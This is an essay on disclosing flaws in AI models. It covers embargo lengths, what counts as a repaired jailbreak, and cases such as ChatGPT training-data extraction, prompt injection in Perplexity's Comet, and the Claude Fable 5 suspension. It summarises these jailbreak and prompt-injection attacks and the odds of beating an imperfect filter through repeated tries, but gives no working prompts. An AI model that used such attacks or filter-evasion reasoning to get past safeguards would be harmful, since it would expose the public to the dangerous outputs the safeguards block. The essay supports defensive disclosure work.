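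If the developers also pay the staff, the clearinghouse has to judge the companies that fund it. A compulsory fee based on each company's revenue would reduce the problem, because a company could not withdraw its money in response to a harsh grade. Only a government could impose such a fee. CERT/CC, which a Pentagon agency founded, is a precedent for public funding, but some foreign developers might hesitate to report their worst flaws to an organization that depends on the US government.

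Neither a clearinghouse nor a panel could force a developer to fix anything. CERT/CC's usual threat to publish the details wouldn't be credible for a biology jailbreak. Either body could still announce that a named model had a serious unfixed jailbreak. Business customers and insurers might respond to the announcement, but it might also attract attackers.

Governments have more power. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In the United States, the Fable 5 suspension showed that the government can act against a model within days. But withdrawing a model is a drastic response to one jailbreak, and officials will rarely want to do it. A law that set a repair deadline for the most severe flaws would be more proportionate. It would also need to define when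 a jailbreak counts as repaired and require someone other than the developer to test whether the model meets that definition.

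## Publishing a flaw before it is fixed

A researcher who has not signed a non-disclosure agreement can usually decide when to publish a flaw, but she may lose her account or a bounty if she publishes early. Publishing early can protect users and push the developer to act, but it can also give attackers a method that still works. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on whether the developer knew about the flaw, how long it had to respond, and whether it could have fixed the flaw.

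### Four situations

Some people publish a flaw without telling the developer first. Longpre and colleagues write that people share many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. The finder gets credit immediately and avoids forms and NDAs, and rival developers can test their own models the same day. But attackers can use the jailbreak until the developer notices the post. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that people publish this way to get attention, to retaliate against a company or to force a quick fix.

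Who is at risk when an unfixed flaw is published depends on the flaw. If someone publishes a bug in a photo viewer, its users are in danger, but they can stop opening images from strangers. The victims of a published jailbreak that produces instructions for a poison may be people who have never used the chatbot and can do nothing to protect themselves. A post about a biased hiring assistant gives attackers almost nothing, and rejected applicants can use it to challenge their rejection, so there is little reason to warn the developer first except to check the facts.

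Other people publish because the developer never answered. By then the company has had a chance to influence the timing, and publication may be the only way left to get its attention. The finder can still choose how much to reveal. When Barton-Cooper wrote about his unanswered report to SpaceXAI, he described what the model had produced but not how he had made it do so. Readers learned that the safeguards had failed but learned little that would help an attacker. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until the company confirms in writing that they may, so a researcher who follows the rules needs a reply before publishing anything about the flaw.

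A third group sets a deadline and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes, even if it hasn't been fixed. This helps later reporters because developers learn that reporters will keep to their deadlines. But it puts users at risk when a developer is working hard on a fix and needs another two weeks.

A flaw may have no known fix. For example, nobody knows how to make a language model that never follows instructions hidden in a web page. A finder who waits for a fix may wait for years while companies sell products with the flaw. If she publishes a general warning instead, customers can decide whether to let such a product read their email. Including a working example would tell customers little more and would greatly help attackers.

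### What "fixed" can mean for a model

The quickest repair is usually a filter. After Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks their technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. That figure alone doesn't show whether the misses are random or all come from one particular wording. If the filter missed one attempt in 100 at random, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, unless Anthropic closed the account first. If one wording caused all the misses, an attacker who found it could get through every time.

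The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. Users had already complained that the model refused too much. Software patches seldom have this drawback. Because filters can, a developer may reasonably accept one it knows is imperfect.

Retraining has a similar limit. A developer that cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40 percent to 2 percent can truthfully announce a 95 percent reduction, but an attacker still has about a 50 percent chance of getting an answer within 35 tries. An agreed test of a repair should therefore set a maximum success rate and a number of tries. The developer and the finder should also repeat the test on later versions, because further training can bring an old flaw back.

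The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, but companies that host the model can add filters, which is a good reason to warn them privately.

The standard 90-day embargo suits a vendor that has to write a patch and test it on many kinds of machine. It suits these cases less well:

- For a jailbreak that a filter can block on the developer's own servers, 90 days is probably too long. Anthropic had its new filter ready within 19 days of the government's order to suspend Fable 5.
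- For a weakness that needs new research, 90 days is too short, and no other number is obviously right.
- For downloaded weights, the embargo can give hosting companies time to prepare but can't end in a complete fix.
- For a chatbot that flatters delusional users, the embargo itself may do harm, because people go on trusting the chatbot for three months while the finder keeps quiet.

### Four cases with dates

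The table gives the timelines of four AI flaws that their finders have published.

| Flaw | Found | Developer told | Fix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT repeated parts of its training data | July 2023 | August 30, 2023 | The model still contained the data | November 28, 2023 |
| Prompt injection in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet | July 25, 2025 | July 25, 2025 | First attempt by July 27; incomplete even after publication | August 20, 2025 |
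| Theft of email data through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature | By June 18, 2025 | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 18, 2025 |
| Universal jailbreak of a SpaceXAI model | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Unknown | August 3, 2026, without the method |

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found the first flaw, waited 90 days after telling OpenAI before publishing. They explained that OpenAI could block their exploit, by stopping ChatGPT from responding to that particular prompt, without fixing the vulnerability. The model would still have memorized the text, and another prompt might bring it out.

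Brave, which makes a competing web browser, mistakenly published a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser before it was fully fixed. Brave had followed the usual steps. It retested Perplexity's first repair, found it incomplete, sent more details and later gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication suggested that the flaw was gone, but one test in which an attack fails is weak evidence that a model is fixed. When Brave tested again after publishing, it found that Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack.

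OpenAI fixed the Deep Research flaw without telling Radware, the security company that had reported it, and confirmed the repair only on September 3, about a month later. Until then, Radware could not be sure whether publishing the flaw would put users in danger.

Advance notice worked better in a 2024 case. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract part of some companies' models through their programming interfaces. They warned the affected companies before publishing and got OpenAI's approval before extracting the relevant part of its models. By the time the paper appeared in March, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack used a feature that the companies could restrict, so this flaw was much more like a software bug than a typical jailbreak is.

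These finders had the skill to retest a fix and wanted to publish their timelines. Their cases leave out reports that nobody wrote about and can't show how quickly developers handle an ordinary report.

### Does publication make companies patch faster?

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software probably leads the vendor to fix it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that publication raised the chance of a patch at any given moment to nearly two and a half times what it would otherwise have been. For example, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would have an even chance of doing so within 69 days. At 2.5 percent a day, it would take 28 days.

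Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. But the researchers could not choose at random which vulnerabilities to publish. People may be more willing to publish a bug when they know a patch is nearly finished or when attackers are already using it, and either would make publication look more effective than it is.

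Deadlines seem to work too, though the evidence comes mostly from the people who set them. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs, 85 percent of them within 90 days. For the 73 bugs both filed and fixed since October 1, 2014, the figure was 95 percent. That second figure makes the policy look better than it should, because Google published it in February 2015, when a bug filed in December could not yet have missed its deadline. Neither figure includes bugs that were still open.

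By the start of 2020, according to Project Zero figures reported by Security Magazine, vendors had fixed 97.7 percent of the bugs it reported to them within the deadline. This figure covers five years and is harder to dismiss. But Project Zero did not report similar bugs to similar vendors without a deadline, so there is no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

Anthropic uses its models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its dashboard shows 5,087 reported to maintainers by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). To the company's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent. This newer figure is much lower than Project Zero's 97.7 percent, but the two are not comparable because many reports were recent, and 3,225 were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. Even so, setting a deadline does not give maintainers the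 staff they need to meet it.

Anthropic has also struggled to keep its own 90-day deadline for publishing findings. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that were past the deadline and still unpublished, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. By November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 extra days for serious overdue bugs. This was kind to volunteers, and publishing the bugs might have been worse. But Google credited its early results to deadlines "enforced consistently", and each extension makes the next deadline easier to ignore.

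It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI models. Publication should put similar pressure on AI developers, since they care about their reputations and their customers read the news. They can also respond faster than most software vendors because they control the servers. However, Arora and colleagues could measure when a vendor released a patch, and AI models have no equally clear event. A developer in a hurry could add a filter for the published prompt and announce a fix while the underlying weakness remained. A study that counted such filters as fixes would overstate how well publication works.

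### Transluce's 60 days

Transluce has written one of the few disclosure policies that treat different AI flaws differently. It classes a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce normally tells the developer first and, if the system is already public, generally publishes within 60 days. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other developers whose models probably have the same weakness.

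Transluce sets no fixed notice period for other problems with a model's behavior, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. It decides in each case whether to publish and whether to give notice, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For the chatbot that flatters delusional users, this reasoning favors publishing early, because the news would help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to an attacker.

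Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition also requires a feasible fix. A universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop would meet the other two conditions but not this one, so the 60-day limit might not apply to one of the most dangerous flaws an evaluator could find.

An exception for dangerous information covers part of this gap. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody can patch the model. Examples include details that would help someone produce CBRN materials or child sexual abuse material. Transluce can give the developer a full account and the public a shorter one.

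Transluce may also hold back some of its attack prompts to check the repair. If the developer blocks every prompt in the report but the withheld ones still work, it has probably filtered the examples without fixing the weakness. This check takes little effort, and individual researchers can also use it to address the problem Brave ran into. However, withholding prompts gives the developer less help, and a developer could fairly complain if the withheld prompts used a different method from the reported ones.

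Almost every commitment in the policy is qualified by "generally" or "may". Transluce can also sign agreements with developers that prevent it from following the policy, although it promises to keep to the policy's spirit. Reporters and developers can predict roughly what Transluce will do, but they can't hold it to a specific date.

### The deadlines AI developers give others

AI developers also find flaws in other people's software, and then they decide when to publish the flaws. Two developers shortened their deadlines in November 2026.

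| Organization | Time before it publishes an unfixed flaw | Effect of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for reports made before 2027 | 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension | Full technical details about 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | Full technical details 30 days after the patch |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | None; the date stays the same |
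| OpenAI | No fixed period | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |

The change to 30 and 45 days appears in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), dated November 16. The older terms come from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), last updated in March. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, instead of 30. It will keep its seven-day limit for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using and agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

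Project Zero no longer gives users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that attackers can use language models to work out the bug from the patch, so the delay may only give users a false sense of secrecy. The team also ignores severity when it sets the date, reasoning that someone else is no more likely to find a severe bug than a mild one. Anthropic, by contrast, sets its dates by severity. Both positions are reasonable, since severity affects how much harm a leak would do even if it doesn't affect the chance of one.

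The companies' main argument is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic on the old beliefs that people fix bugs at human speed and that two people rarely find the same one: "Neither assumption holds today." Zorz (2026) reports recent evidence against the second belief in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The security company Calif found a flaw in the programming language PHP with the help of an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and one more.

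Critics worry about the people who must fix the flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before worse ones reported by others. Anthropic tries to ease the pressure by including a patch or other guidance with its reports when it can.

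These objections are much weaker when the vendor is a large AI company with paid staff and control of its own servers. If Anthropic expects volunteers to fix a serious bug within 30 days, it is hard to see why it should need to keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely after blocking it. The argument about secrets also applies to jailbreaks, since someone else may already have the one a researcher reports.

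Nobody should publish a working biology jailbreak simply because 30 days have passed. A deadline could instead set when the finder may announce that a flaw exists, which model has it and how long the developer has known. In 2025, Willis announced that Project Zero would try naming vendors and products within about a week of reporting a flaw, which shows that a finder can announce a flaw without publishing its details. Zorz reports OpenAI's warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and an announcement about a jailbreak might lead thousands of people to look for it. Waiting longer to announce it, perhaps until the developer has had 30 days to add a filter, would reduce that risk.

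OpenAI's position is the least consistent. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable. OpenAI normally seeks the vendor's consent before publishing a flaw, but it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond, hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or seems unlikely to act. These exceptions are sensible, but OpenAI's own bounty programs let outsiders publish only with its permission. Zorz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was asking maintainers and researchers how long disclosure periods should be. It could start by allowing outsiders the same exceptions.

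### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report about a jailbreak had larger effects than any public one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's researchers then used a series of prompts to get it to provide information useful in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

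Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an order under export control law. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship at once, so it switched both models off for everyone.

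The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". IBTimes UK reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Such calls suggest that the order was not a complete surprise, but they may have come very shortly before it, or the officials may not have described the problem as a national security threat.

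They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic considered it minor because the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few simple, known software vulnerabilities. The order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description. Sacks called the source of the report a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. That partner was also Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, which made its motives harder to judge.

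| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| Between June 9 and 12 | Amazon's chief executive tells senior US officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models and publishes a statement |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with the new filter |

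The public learned of the jailbreak on the day of the order, before it was fixed. Anthropic's statement described what the jailbreak had produced but not the prompts behind it, which gave attackers little direct help. Switching the model off also protected the public more completely than any embargo could have, because nobody could use the jailbreak on a model that was not running. But every customer lost the model for more than two weeks, including those who used it to find and repair vulnerabilities in their own software.

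The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 even though the new filter does not block every jailbreak attempt. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. Officials in effect accepted a low jailbreak success rate as a fix, but they did not set a threshold that other developers could plan for, and a future administration might set a different standard. Anthropic promised to share new jailbreaks with the government quickly and to staff its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

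The case also shows how much a report's effect can depend on who sends it. Amazon's chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary, and all users lost access to a model within three days of its release because of a finding that Anthropic considered minor. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI about a chemical weapon received only an automated reply.
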